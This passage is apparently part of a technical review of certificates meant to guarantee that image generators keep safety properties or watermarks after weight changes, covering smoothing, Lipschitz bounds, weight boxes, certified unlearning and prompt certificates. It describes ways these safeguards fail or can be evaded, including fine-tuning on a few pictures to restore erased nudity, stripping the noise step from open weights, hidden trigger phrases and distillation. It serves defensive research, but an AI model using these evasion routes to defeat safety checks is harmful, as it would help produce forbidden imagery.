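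This argument doesn't cover all fine-tuning. A deliberate attacker would use pictures of the erased concept, which may well produce signals outside the recorded directions. Adam also rescales each weight's update separately, which can move the overall change out of those directions even when the model is trained only on permitted pictures.

### Why a flatter model does not get a much longer certificate

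Training with noise and training against simulated attacks are both meant to move the model's weights into a region where nearby weights are also safe. A simple approximation shows why this can slow real fine-tuning and still leave the certified radius very small.

Suppose that near θ the harm rises quadratically, by ½ · vᵀHv for a weight change v, and that H has no negative eigenvalues. The eigenvalues measure how sharply the harm rises in different directions. If tr(H) is their sum, Gaussian noise raises the harm on average by

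c = ½ · σ² · tr(H)

A random change of length L raises the harm by about (L²/σ²) · c/d. The worst change of the same length can raise it by up to (L²/σ²) · c, which happens if all the curvature lies in one direction. With σ = 0.01, d = 860 million and c = 0.01, a random change needs a length of 293 to add 0.01 to the harm, while a worst-case change might need a length of only 0.01.

Suppose that training reduces tr(H) by a factor of ten, with the curvature falling equally in all directions. Every change can then be about 3.2 times longer before it does the same damage. This would be a real gain against ordinary fine-tuning, which follows neither the worst directions nor random ones. But the worst-case length would grow only from 0.01 to about 0.03.

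ResAlign and Patronus use training more efficiently than parameter smoothing does, because they concentrate on the directions in parameter space that simulated fine-tuning takes. They can make those directions much safer while leaving others unchanged, but a certificate has to cover all of them.

An owner could certify a ResAlign or Patronus model by adding noise to its weights and counting forbidden images, since the Gaussian bound applies however the model was trained. The certified radius would improve only if training kept the noisy copies safe and usable at a larger σ, and neither method trains for that. Suppose the smoothed rate of forbidden images is 0.1% and the owner wants it to stay below 1% after any weight change of length 0.2, the shortest deliberate attack that Qi and colleagues tried on their watermark. The noise level σ would have to be about 0.26, or 13 times the size of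 a typical weight (0.02).

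## Certificates that do not rely on weight smoothing

Gaussian smoothing gives small certified radii partly because the only information it uses about a network is how often its noisy copies pass a test. Researchers have also derived guarantees from the sampling equation, from the arithmetic inside each layer, and from noise added during training. Another certificate covers changes to the prompt instead of the weights. None of these yet guarantees that a full-sized image generator keeps a behaviour under fine-tuning, but they fall short for different reasons.

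### Comparing two samplers step by step

A standard diffusion sampler adds fresh noise at every denoising step. This noise makes the outputs of two slightly different networks hard to tell apart, much as weight noise does in smoothing. A guarantee based on this sampling noise would apply to the model without any noise on its weights.

The theory treats denoising as a continuous process and rescales the network's noise prediction to s_θ = −ε_θ/√(1−ᾱ_t), called the score function. This function is unrelated to the test scores used in smoothing. Over a short time dt, the sampler moves the image by an amount that includes g(t)² · s_θ · dt, where g(t) is a preset function, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation g(t) · √dt.

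Suppose the original weights θ and the fine-tuned weights θ′ both start from the same noisy image. Their next images follow two Gaussian distributions with the same spread, whose centres are g² · ‖s_θ − s_θ′‖ · dt apart. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance, which here equals ½ · g² · ‖s_θ − s_θ′‖² · dt. These divergences add up over the steps, and looking only at the final image can't increase the total. Therefore

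KL ≤ ½ ∫ g(t)² · E‖s_θ(z_t, t) − s_θ′(z_t, t)‖² dt

where the average E is over the images z_t that the original model passes through while sampling.

This inequality is an application of Girsanov's theorem, which *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (2023) states for any two processes with the same noise but different drift. Theorists normally use the theorem to compare a trained network with a perfect one. *Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (2022) applies it to samplers with finitely many steps, and *Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization* (2023) requires only that the total error between the two networks be finite. *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (2026) treats the inequality as the standard bound and derives a better one.

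The argument fails for samplers that add no noise, such as the deterministic samplers many people use with Stable Diffusion. With these samplers, each network's next image is a single point, so the bound is infinite.

With a stochastic sampler, a provider who has both sets of weights can estimate the right-hand side. The provider generates images with the original model, compares the two networks' predictions at every step, and averages the squared differences. The result limits the change in every property of the images. But unless the provider can prove an upper limit on the squared differences, a finite sample gives only an estimate, not a certificate. The estimate also covers only that fine-tuned model.

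### Lipschitz bounds in the weights

To cover every weight change up to a given size, an owner needs a constant K such that

‖s_θ(z, t) − s_θ′(z, t)‖ ≤ K · ‖δ‖₂ for all z and t

K is a Lipschitz constant in the weights, a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its weights move. With G for the integral of g(t)² over time, the Girsanov bound becomes KL ≤ ½ · G · K² · ‖δ‖₂². Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance to √(KL/2), then gives

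TV ≤ ½ · K · √G · ‖δ‖₂

Suppose a generator outputs a single number and has two weights, with s_θ(z) = θ₁ · tanh(z) + θ₂. A weight change δ alters the output by δ₁ · tanh(z) + δ₂. Since tanh never exceeds 1 in size, the output changes by at most √2 · ‖δ‖₂, so K = √2. If G = 10 and the weights move by 0.05, the KL divergence is at most 0.025 and no event's probability can change by more than about 0.11. Something that appears in 1% of the original outputs can therefore appear in at most about 12% after the change. Applying the KL bound directly to that event, without Pinsker's inequality, lowers the limit to about 5%.

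The Girsanov bound would be competitive with smoothing if K were moderate. Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.01 keeps the total variation distance below 0.1 for weight changes up to about 0.0025. With G = 10, the Girsanov bound does better if K is below 25, and it doesn't require running a noisy model.

The provable constants for large networks are far higher. The usual calculation starts with how much each layer can stretch its input. For a linear layer, this is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix. For a whole network with ordinary activation functions, the standard bound is the product of all the spectral norms (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). This product limits the response to changes in the input, but it also matters for changes to the weights. As Newhouse, Hess and colleagues explain in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*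 (2025), a change to an early layer's weights affects the output through all the later layers, so its effect depends on how much those layers can amplify their input.

The product grows exponentially with depth. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) raises this objection to using the product for damaged weights, noting that spectral norms are rarely below 1. For 50 layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, the product is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. If K were that large, the guarantee above would cover weight changes only up to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. In 32-bit storage, a weight near 0.02 cannot change by less than about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the certificate would cover only the unchanged model.

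Newhouse and colleagues measured how much accuracy a language model loses when its input–output constant must stay small. They trained models with 145 million weights while limiting the size of every weight matrix. A model with a proven constant below 10 predicted 21% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the proven constant rise to 10²⁶⁴.

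The true sensitivity of that model is probably far lower. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was only 160, which suggests that its layers don't all amplify the same signal as strongly as they could. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also calls the product bound overly conservative, and better methods exist. But computing the exact constant is intractable, and a certificate can use only a proven bound.

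Diffusion models add two difficulties. Standard self-attention, which Stable Diffusion's UNet uses, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so Newhouse and colleagues had to modify it. Stable Diffusion also usually amplifies the prompt's effect by combining predictions made with and without it. At the common guidance scale of 7.5, the combined prediction can change by up to 14 times as much as either one, which raises the KL bound by a factor of up to 196.

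Latif, Dailey and colleagues take a similar approach for language models in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026). They limit how far training can move the weights and multiply that distance by an assumed Lipschitz constant to bound the change in the rate of unsafe answers. They never estimate the constant, and describe the result as "a statement about staying close to the starting model, not a safety certificate".

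### Boxes of safe weights

An owner can instead calculate what happens inside the network for a whole range of weights at once. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues do this in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) to look for a locally invariant domain, a connected region of weight space that contains the current model and in which every model meets a stated requirement, such as at least 90% accuracy on an earlier task. The model still meets the requirement after fine-tuning with any data and any algorithm, as long as the final weights stay in the region.

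Their regions are boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. An update is easy to keep inside a box by setting any weight that passes a limit back to that limit. To prove that the whole box is safe, which is harder, they use abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification that follows sets of possible values through a calculation instead of single values.

If a neuron has inputs 2 and 1, and its weights lie in [0.9, 1.1] and [−0.6, −0.4], its output lies between 0.9 × 2 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 1.1 × 2 − 0.4 = 1.8. The next layer combines the interval [1.2, 1.8] with the intervals of its own weights. The final layer gives each class a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest score of the correct class exceeds the highest score of every other class, every model whose weights lie within the given weight intervals classifies that example correctly.

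The calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network and uses no random weight noise. The only sampling error comes from the owner testing a finite number of examples. Because the method uses the network's structure, it is not subject to the dimension limits that apply to smoothing.

To find a large box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues maximise

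size of the box + λ · (allowed error − worst-case error in the box)

The search alternates between two steps. One adjusts the box to increase this expression, and the other raises the penalty λ if the box exceeds the error limit or lowers λ if the error is below the limit. Accuracy changes in jumps and so provides no gradient to follow, so the search uses the average probability of the correct class instead. The finished box is then checked against true accuracy, so a poor search can produce a small box but not a false certificate.

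A bigger box isn't necessarily more useful, because the search tended to give wide ranges to weights that hardly mattered and almost no range to those needed for the next task. In one MNIST experiment, a model trained inside an ordinary box reached 20% accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the search used examples from the second task to decide which weights to free and fixed the other 82.5%.

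The largest network they certified in full was a digit classifier with two convolutional layers and one dense layer, which by its description has at most about 65,000 weights. For CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-18 but certified only the final classification layer. If that is a single linear layer, as the main text describes, it contains about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights. For hate speech and sentiment, they trained a linear layer on text representations from existing language models, whose weights stayed fixed.

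Within these limits, the method worked well. Accuracy on the digits and CIFAR-10 was generally competitive with methods that have no guarantee. In the text experiments, the certified minimum accuracy on the first task was often substantial, though accuracy on the new task was sometimes slightly lower. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds instead of 16, including 13 seconds to compute the box.

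For the last layer, the intervals are exact for each example because its inputs are fixed numbers and each class score uses its own weights. In deeper networks, the calculation ignores that several values depend on the same weights. If two neurons copy the value in [1.2, 1.8] and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the true answer is always 0, but the intervals give [−0.6, 0.6]. These errors accumulate with depth and width, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may have almost no freedom to change.

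This problem would be far worse in a diffusion model, which passes the image through the same UNet tens of times. If each of 50 denoising steps made the intervals 1.5 times as wide, they would end up about 600 million times as wide. The method also assumes that activation functions never decrease, but the SiLU function in Stable Diffusion's UNet decreases for some negative inputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say there are ways to relax this assumption. With current methods, the most likely result seems to be a box that leaves no practical room for fine-tuning.

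### Certified removal of training data

Certified unlearning addresses a different request, which is to delete certain training examples from a finished model. Ideally the owner would retrain without them. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues give a cheaper procedure in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) and prove that its result is hard to distinguish from a reference model that never had the examples. Let M be the model after unlearning and M₀ the result of applying the same procedure to a model trained without the deleted data. For any set O of possible models,

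P(M in O) ≤ e^κ · P(M₀ in O) + ν

and the same holds with M and M₀ exchanged. The privacy literature writes this pair of constants as ε and δ. With κ = 1 and ν = 0.00001, an outcome that has a 1% chance under M₀ has at most a 2.7% chance under M.

The procedure first shrinks the weights to a length of at most C₀. It then fine-tunes on the remaining data, limiting the length of each gradient and adding Gaussian noise:

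θ_{t+1} = θ_t − γ · [ clipped gradient + λ · θ_t ] + noise

After the initial shrinking, the models trained with and without the deleted data are at most 2C₀ apart. Clipping the gradients limits how much further apart each step can push them, and the noise gradually hides the difference. Unlike the noise in smoothing, this noise becomes part of the weights the owner releases.

The noise is very large. The simplest version adds it all at once, and with κ = 1 and ν = 0.00001, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of about 9.7 × C₀, almost ten times the length of the whole shrunken weight vector. Spreading the noise over many steps reduces the amount added at each one, but it can still be large. In one CIFAR-10 run by Koloskova and colleagues with a network of 20,000 weights, the noise at a single step had a typical length of 35, while C₀ was 20.

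Accuracy in that run fell almost to zero during the 30 noisy steps and recovered in later training without noise. Koloskova and colleagues reached 40% accuracy after 10 epochs and 50% after 23, while retraining from scratch took 18 and 30 epochs. They also tested a network of about 4,000 weights for digits and a three-layer classifier on top of a frozen ResNet-18. In the ResNet-18 test on CIFAR-100, reaching 60% took 32 epochs, only two fewer than retraining.

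They attribute the quick recovery to useful information that remains in the model. This is hard to believe given the settings of that CIFAR-10 run, where the λ term halves the weights at every step. After 30 steps, the original weights have shrunk to less than a billionth of their size, under noise of 0.25 per weight.

Dolgova and Stich make a more general objection in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026). The proof holds for any two starting models, including one with random weights. If the procedure reliably produced a good model from the trained weights, it would have to produce an almost equally good one from random weights in the same number of steps, which would make it a faster way to train from scratch. A procedure whose guarantee covers every starting point therefore can't be both highly accurate and much faster than retraining.

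The damage is worse in larger networks. When Dolgova and Stich applied the method to ViT-Tiny, an image classifier with between five and six million weights, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further steps.

Their version divides weight space into perpendicular blocks and adds noise to one block at a time, freezing the others. With ten equal blocks, the noise vector at each step is about 3.2 times shorter than if every block received noise at once, although the noise on each weight is the same size. Smoothing within a subspace covers only changes inside that subspace, whereas this procedure eventually adds noise to every block. In a test that deleted one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, it reached 83.4% test accuracy in 51 seconds, compared with 86.1% in 46 minutes for retraining.

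They also replace the worst-case distance 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the two trained models, based on ten pairs of training runs. This answers their own objection about random starting points, but it makes the certificate depend on the estimate. Even if they use the largest of the ten measured distances, they can say with 95% confidence only that at least about 74% of such pairs are no farther apart than that.

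The privacy levels are a more serious weakness. Some digit experiments use κ = 30 and 60. At κ = 30, an outcome with a one-in-ten-trillion chance under the reference model could be certain under the unlearned one. The settings for one group of CIFAR-10 experiments list κ = 165,000, which rules out practically nothing.

If κ were small, this kind of guarantee would have an advantage over every other certificate discussed here, because later fine-tuning can't undo it. As long as the fine-tuning doesn't use the deleted data, applying it to both M and M₀ can't make them easier to tell apart, so the inequality would still hold however far an attacker moved the weights.

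But the inequality concerns training data, not abilities. Koloskova and colleagues distinguish their goal from removing a concept. A model that has forgotten every photograph from one website may still draw nudity it learned elsewhere. Even if the owner identified and deleted every nude image, an attacker could teach the model nudity again with new ones. The certificate would guarantee only that this is about as hard as teaching a model that had never seen a nude image, and DreamBooth can teach a generator an unfamiliar subject from a few pictures.

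### Certificates over prompts

The certificate by Mansi and colleagues for erased concepts concerns an ability of the model, but it covers changes to the prompt's encoding, not to the weights.

They first train a linear classifier to separate prompts that contain the concept from neutral ones, which gives a direction in the space of encodings. They then take 600 prompts about the concept and move each one's encoding along this direction by many random amounts. A second classifier checks that the encoding still contains the concept. If it does, the model generates an image and a third classifier looks for the concept there. At 99% confidence,

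leakage rate ≤ p₁ + p₂ + e₁ + e₂ + 0.04

where p₁ is the share of encodings that lost the concept, p₂ is the share of images that show it, and e₁ and e₂ are the measured error rates of the encoding and image classifiers. The 0.04 allows for sampling error. The bound includes p₁ because the proof cautiously counts every failed encoding as a leak.

For violent content in SDXL-Turbo before any erasure, the bound is 73.7%, the sum of terms of 26.8%, 15.8%, 13.4%, 13.7% and 4%. The image classifier found violence in only 15.8% of the images, so most of the bound comes from caution and measurement error.

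Mansi and colleagues tested six methods for erasing artistic styles, celebrities and harmful content from SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo. Their bounds averaged 16.2 percentage points above the success rates of automated prompt attacks. The largest gap was for celebrities erased from SD-Turbo by a method called SSD, where the bound was 65.2% and the best attack succeeded 13.3% of the time. For harmful content erased from the same model by UCE, the bound was 49.2% and the best attack succeeded 48.3% of the time.

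They interpret the gaps as leakage that the attacks missed. Part of each gap may be missed leakage, but a bound that adds classifier errors and failed encodings will often exceed the attack rate even if no leakage remains, so the gap alone doesn't show that the attacks missed any.

Some of the low bounds are also puzzling. The reported bound for styles erased from SD-Turbo by UCE is 5.1%, and the sampling allowance alone accounts for 4 points of that. This leaves 1.1 points for everything else, but the reported accuracies of the SD-Turbo classifiers imply errors of about 6% and 7%. The formula could give 5.1% only if the classifiers for those styles were nearly perfect.

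The roughly 138,000 trials on encodings all start from the same 600 prompts. They therefore support a statement about the neighbourhoods of those prompts, but not about how the model responds to prompts outside that set.

Fine-tuning invalidates the bound because p₂ comes from images generated by one fixed set of weights. The theorem has no term for a weight change δ, so after even a tiny change, the old measurement proves nothing about the new model. The model's behavior can change a lot, since training on four dog pictures was enough to bring nudity back in some erased models. An owner can recertify a fine-tuned model in about 25 minutes on one A100 processor, but the result applies only to that model and provides no guarantee before fine-tuning.

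An owner could combine this method with parameter smoothing by drawing fresh weight noise for every trial. The combined certificate would cover both altered prompts and altered weights, but its radius in weight space would be as small as with parameter smoothing alone.

### What each certificate needs

| Certificate | Property | Allowed change | Largest model tested | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
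| Girsanov bound with a Lipschitz constant | Probability of any event in the generated images | Any weight change up to a set length | None for weight changes | A known, small Lipschitz constant in the weights, and a sampler that adds noise |
| Locally invariant domain (Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues) | Accuracy on an earlier task | Any update that stays inside a box | Small digit classifier in full; only the final layers of ResNet-18 | Intervals stay narrow through the network, and someone enforces the box |
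| Noisy fine-tuning (Koloskova and colleagues) | Similarity to a model trained without the deleted data | Any later training without the deleted data | 20,000 weights in full; a classifier on top of frozen ResNet-18 | The model can recover from heavy noise |
| Block-wise noisy fine-tuning (Dolgova and Stich) | The same | The same | ResNet-18, about 11 million weights | The estimated distance between the two trained models is correct |
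| Prompt certificate (Mansi and colleagues) | Average rate at which an erased concept reappears | Changes to the prompt's encoding along one direction | SDXL-Turbo | The weights stay fixed, and the measured classifier errors are accurate |

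## Where the guarantees stop for deployed generators

A weight-smoothing certificate applies to a model with random noise added to its weights. Whether it also applies to the deployed model depends on who adds the noise and how far the weights have moved.

### Who adds the noise

The proof assumes a fixed change δ to the weights and averages over noise that is independent of δ. The noise therefore has to be added after the attacker has finished changing the weights.

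A watermark check can meet this condition. Qi and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could get a copy of a suspect model through forensic work, a platform's stored files or a legal request. The authority then draws the noise itself, so the thief can't influence it. But a thief could hand over a different model from the one in use, so the authority also needs evidence that the model it received is the deployed one.

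A certificate against forbidden images offers less protection when the model's weights are open. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable any safeguard outside the model. A noise step is one such safeguard. They also report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The people who make this material run the models themselves and can remove the noise step, so a proof about the noised model does not limit what they generate.

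The guarantee doesn't hold if the developer adds noise once and publishes the noisy weights. The proof assumes that δ doesn't depend on the noise, but an attacker who can see the published weights can choose δ to target their nearest weak point.

Open release is also irreversible. As Casper and colleagues note, the developer of a closed model can patch or withdraw it after finding a hazard. If someone finds a mistake in an open model's certificate, the developer can retract the certificate, but copies of the model stay in circulation.

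Hosted fine-tuning is more promising because the provider keeps the weights. The provider can measure the weight change δ, refuse or shrink it if it is large, and add fresh noise each time it generates an image. Whether the service remains useful to customers depends on how far fine-tuning normally moves the weights.

### How far fine-tuning moves a diffusion model

The certified radius for the Stable Diffusion watermark is about 0.015 in ordinary ℓ2 distance. The training settings can provide an estimate of how far fine-tuning moves the parameters.

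To rank the UNet's layers by how much they change, Qi and colleagues trained all the weights for 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. If they used Adam, as is usual, the first step alone had a length of about 0.29, twenty times the certified radius.

Later steps partly cancel earlier ones. If each weight's steps go up or down at random, the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps and reaches about 21 after 5,000 steps. If every weight kept moving in one direction, the distance would reach about 1,500. Real training falls between these two cases, so 21 is a rough figure and may well be too low.

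The length of the first step is harder to calculate for LoRA because the optimizer updates B and A, not the weight matrix itself. *On the Crucial Role of Initialization for Matrix Factorization* (2024) lists common settings for DreamBooth with LoRA on Stable Diffusion v1.4: rank 4, a learning rate of 0.0001 and 500 steps, applied to the attention matrices. Those matrices hold about 94 million weights. B starts at zero, and Adam's first step sets each of its entries to about plus or minus 0.0001. The change to the layer is BA, so its size also depends on the random numbers in A. Common initializations give A entries of around 0.02 or 0.25, so the first step has a length of about 0.04 or 0.5, respectively.

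| Change to Stable Diffusion's UNet | Approximate ℓ2 length |
|---|---|
| Certified radius of the watermark | 0.015 |
| LoRA with DreamBooth, first step | 0.04 to 0.5 |
| LoRA with DreamBooth, 500 steps | 0.8 to 11 |
| DreamBooth on all weights, learning rate 0.000005, 1,000 steps | 4.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate 0.00001, first step | 0.29 |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate 0.00001, 5,000 steps | 21 |

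The figures for whole runs assume that steps cancel randomly. These figures could be off by a factor of several and the comparison would still hold, because even the first step of each method is longer than the certified radius.

Some direct measurements suggest much shorter distances. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the ℓ2 distance between a language model with half a billion weights and its fine-tuned versions. After 16 steps, it was 0.00013 for full fine-tuning and 0.000000095 for LoRA. Both would be well within a radius of 0.015. But the full fine-tuning figure after one step, 0.000013, is thousands of times smaller than Adam would produce at a learning rate of 0.00001, so either the training was extremely gentle or the distance is an average per weight. The comparison between the two methods is more informative. In the same 16 steps, LoRA moved the model less than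 a thousandth as far as full fine-tuning. In practice, people train LoRA with a higher learning rate and for longer, which removes much of this difference.

Distance is also a poor guide to which customers are dangerous. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on sets of one to six pictures, keeping every other setting the same. Smaller sets produced larger weight changes, probably because the model overfits a few pictures faster. They could estimate the number of pictures from the size of the change in each layer alone, with an average error of 0.43. A limit on ‖δ‖ would therefore restrict a customer with two photographs more than one with six, whatever the photographs show. In the language-model runs described earlier, fine-tuning on harmful requests moved the weights less than the harmless runs did.

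### Rounding and larger models

A model can leave the certified region without any training. Converting 860 million weights near 0.02 from 32 to 16 bits moves the model by about 0.13, nearly nine times the watermark's certified radius. The 16-bit numbers around 0.02 are 0.0000153 apart, so the typical rounding error per weight is that spacing divided by √12, or 0.0000044. Multiplying this error by √860,000,000 gives the total distance.

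Most real weights are smaller than 0.02 and some are much larger, but this spread makes little difference. If the weights follow a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, rounding moves the model by a total of 0.12. This kind of rounding moves a model by about 0.0002 of the length of its weight vector, so the typical weight would have to be below 0.0024 to stay within the radius of 0.015. The widest convolutions in this UNet combine 23,040 inputs into each output, and PyTorch, the software most people train with, would by default start even those weights at about 0.004. Most other layers start higher. Training would have to shrink the weights considerably for rounding to stay within the radius.

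Layer-adaptive noise doesn't help here. If rounding causes the same error in every layer, then for a fixed noise budget, the resulting change is at least as large relative to layer-adaptive noise as it is relative to uniform noise.

The theorem doesn't cover a thief who only saves the file in a smaller format, although the watermark survived even 8-bit storage in Qi and colleagues' tests. An owner can partly avoid the problem by rounding the model first and certifying the rounded version, but a thief may choose another format. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announces an open image generator with 5.6 billion parameters and three official compressed builds, two in 8-bit formats and one in a 4-bit format. Each build would need its own certificate. If typical weights are near 0.02 and the 8-bit integers have to cover a range of 0.08 in each direction, rounding moves the whole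 model by about 14.

For a provider that runs the noised model, it matters whether the weights are rounded before or after noise is added. If the provider adds noise at full precision and then rounds, the rounding is part of the test, just like the sampler, and the proof still holds. If it rounds first, the rounding error counts towards δ.

As a generator gets larger, the noise vector and the fine-tuning steps get longer, but the certified radius for a given σ stays the same. *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) describes an open model with 30 billion parameters. It generates images token by token rather than by diffusion, but the Gaussian proof doesn't depend on the architecture. At σ = 0.01, the noise vector is about 1,730 long, while the certified radius is at most 0.038 even if all 100,000 sampled noisy copies pass. Converting 30 billion weights near 0.02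 to 16 bits would move the model by about 0.76, and one Adam step at a learning rate of 0.00001 would move it by 1.7.

### A hosted service that enforces the limit

A provider can make every fine-tuned model satisfy the certificate. After training, it measures the distance from the original weights and, if that exceeds the radius R, replaces δ with

δ′ = δ · R / ‖δ‖₂

Rescaling the change in weights shortens it but keeps its direction. The provider has to measure the change from the certified weights every time. If it measured each round of fine-tuning from the previous one, a customer could submit ten jobs, each just inside the limit, and end up as far as nearly ten radii from the certified weights.

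The training method can also impose the limit. *DeLoRA* (Bini, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) rescales LoRA's matrices at every step so that the low-rank term for a weight matrix W can't exceed λ‖W‖ in length, however high the learning rate. The paper reports that in tests of subject-driven generation with Stable Diffusion, this matched or beat rival methods and tolerated a wider range of learning rates. A provider would have to change two details. DeLoRA normally learns λ during training, so the provider would have to fix λ to put a fixed limit on the length. DeLoRA also begins by subtracting the initial low-rank term from the original weights, so the model can end up 2λ‖W‖ from where it started. For Stable Diffusion's attention matrices, with weights near 0.02, staying within 0.015 would require a λ of about 0.00004.

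Keeping fine-tuning within the certified radius does not guarantee that it does anything useful for the customer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, who enforce certified boxes of weights, note that an update rule that does nothing satisfies their definition of safety. Cutting a LoRA update of length 0.8 to 0.015 leaves less than 2% of the change.

Adding noise only in the directions that customers can change gives a better result. Suppose the provider freezes A, with perpendicular rows of length 1, and trains only B, at rank 4 in the attention matrices. This leaves about 400,000 trainable numbers. Noise of σ = 0.01 on all 94 million attention weights has a length of 97, and noise of the same length on B alone has σ = 0.15. If the model tolerates this, and a detector fires on 0.1% of the images generated with this noise, the rate stays below 1% for any change up to 0.76σ, or 0.12. The first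 Adam step at a learning rate of 0.0001 has length 0.06, and a run of 500 steps would cover about 1.4 under the same assumption of random cancellation. The provider would have to scale the finished change down to about 8% of its length. Keeping the change within the 0.12 limit throughout training would probably make better use of this small allowance.

The restricted noise also needs much less memory. With noise on the whole UNet, every image needs its own noisy copy of the weights. Each copy takes 1.7 gigabytes in 16 bits, so a batch of eight images needs 14 gigabytes. For a generator with 5.6 billion parameters, the same batch needs 90 gigabytes. Noise on B takes under a megabyte per image, and all the images can share the other weights.

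It is uncertain how bad images from a model with noised weights would look. At σ = 0.01, the noise is half the size of a typical weight. Qi and colleagues trained a watermark to survive this noise, but customers need the whole image to remain usable. *Assessing the Quality of Denoising Diffusion Models in Wasserstein Distance* (2025) gives some grounds for optimism. When random noise was added to the network's output at every denoising step, image quality suffered only moderately up to a noise scale of about 1 for faces and about 2 for small photographs, then fell sharply. The shape of the noise distribution hardly mattered.

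That noise was new at each step, so much of it could average out over the run. Weight noise normally stays the same for the whole image, so its errors can build up. A provider could draw new weight noise at every step, but then the customer's change shifts every draw. Over 50 steps the combined shift has length √50 · ‖δ‖₂, which divides the certified radius by about seven. In the example, the radius would fall from 0.12 to about 0.016.

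A provider could also skip the noise and test each finished model directly. As with the noised model, generating 6,900 images without a detection, which takes about four hours, establishes with 99.9% confidence that the detection rate on the test prompts is below 0.1%. The result applies to the model without noise, at full image quality, however far the weights have moved. For most providers, direct testing looks like the better option.

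The provider computes the certificate once, while direct testing takes four hours for every customer, perhaps many times longer than the fine-tuning itself. The certificate also protects against hidden triggers. A customer could train a model to behave well on ordinary prompts and generate forbidden images only after an odd phrase, which a test on ordinary prompts would miss. Inside the certified ball, the Gaussian bound holds separately for every prompt, including that phrase. If the original noised model responded to it with forbidden images 0.1% of the time, the fine-tuned one can do so at most 1% of the time. The provider doesn't know which phrase to measure, but it has reason to expect a low starting rate for a phrase that meant nothing to the original model.

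### Changes that distance does not describe

Some changes lie outside every ball around θ, or the distance fails to register them at all.

Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one. If the new network has a different number of weights, the difference δ between the two weight vectors is undefined. Distillation is an ordinary step in publishing a generator. Black Forest Labs, for example, released a base model meant for fine-tuning alongside a distilled version that needs fewer denoising steps. A watermark may carry over to a distilled copy, because the copy learns from the original's images, but no bound on ‖δ‖ can guarantee it.

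An added module, such as a separate adapter, can change the generated images without changing any of the original weights, so the distance measured on those weights is zero. Merging the adapter into the weights before measuring solves this for LoRA, but not for modules that have no equivalent in the original network.

Replacing the text encoder has a similar effect. Qi and colleagues add noise only to the UNet. They criticise some earlier watermarks because a thief could swap out the image decoder that contains them, yet their check depends on the text encoder to turn the word "cat" into numbers. An authority can guard against a simple swap by running the suspect UNet with the owner's encoder. If the thief has also retrained the UNet to work with a new encoder, the authority must account for that change too.

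Other changes move the weights a long way without altering any image. The order of the neurons inside a layer is arbitrary, so reordering them along with the matching connections in the next layer leaves the function unchanged. If almost all the weights in the UNet changed places, the distance could be around 800. This doesn't affect the certificate, because Gaussian noise with the same σ throughout a layer has the same distribution in any order, which leaves the smoothed score unchanged.

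Rescaling, which multiplies one matrix and divides another by the same factor, can also preserve the function. But σ stays fixed, so the noise becomes weaker relative to the first matrix and stronger relative to the second. The noisy copies then behave differently, even though the plain model works as before. A careful authority would return the suspect model to the owner's original scale before adding noise, but Qi and colleagues' procedure doesn't include this step.

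Casper and colleagues describe long supply chains in which different people, often in different countries, modify and redistribute an open model. Each person might stay within a small distance of the version they downloaded, but these distances can add up, and they may not know how far the model has moved from the certified original.

### When the detector is wrong

A certificate for forbidden images bounds how often a detector fires. The two kinds of detector error affect it differently.

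False alarms weaken the guarantee by raising the starting rate. If a detector flags 1% of harmless pictures, the guarantee for even a perfectly safe model can only limit the flagged rate to 9% after a parameter change of length σ.

The guarantee is misleading when the detector misses forbidden images, because the certificate limits only the rate of detections. Suppose that limit is 1.8% and the detector misses one forbidden image in five. The true rate could then be as high as 1.8% / 0.8, or 2.25%. This assumes that the detector still misses one in five after fine-tuning. It may miss many more if the attacker has taught the model a style that the detector has never seen.

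Inside the certified radius, the owner can use human judgement instead of an automatic detector, because the proof holds for any score. People can look at images from the original noised model and mark the forbidden ones, including those a detector would miss. The Gaussian bound limits how often such images can appear after any change within the radius, so nobody has to label images from the fine-tuned model. Labelling 6,900 images at five seconds each takes less than ten hours. People disagree about borderline pictures, so the owner would still need a written definition and more than one reviewer.

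Outside the radius, better labels for the original model don't help. They give an accurate starting rate but no limit on what happens next.

### Is a limited guarantee worth having?

Cullen and colleagues argue in a position paper that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. They write about classifiers and altered inputs, but most of their argument also applies to altered weights.

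A certificate measures how far an attacker must go to change an answer, not whether the answer is right, so even an input that an attacker has already altered can be certified. Similarly, a weight certificate guarantees that a measured rate won't change much, even if the detector measured the wrong thing.

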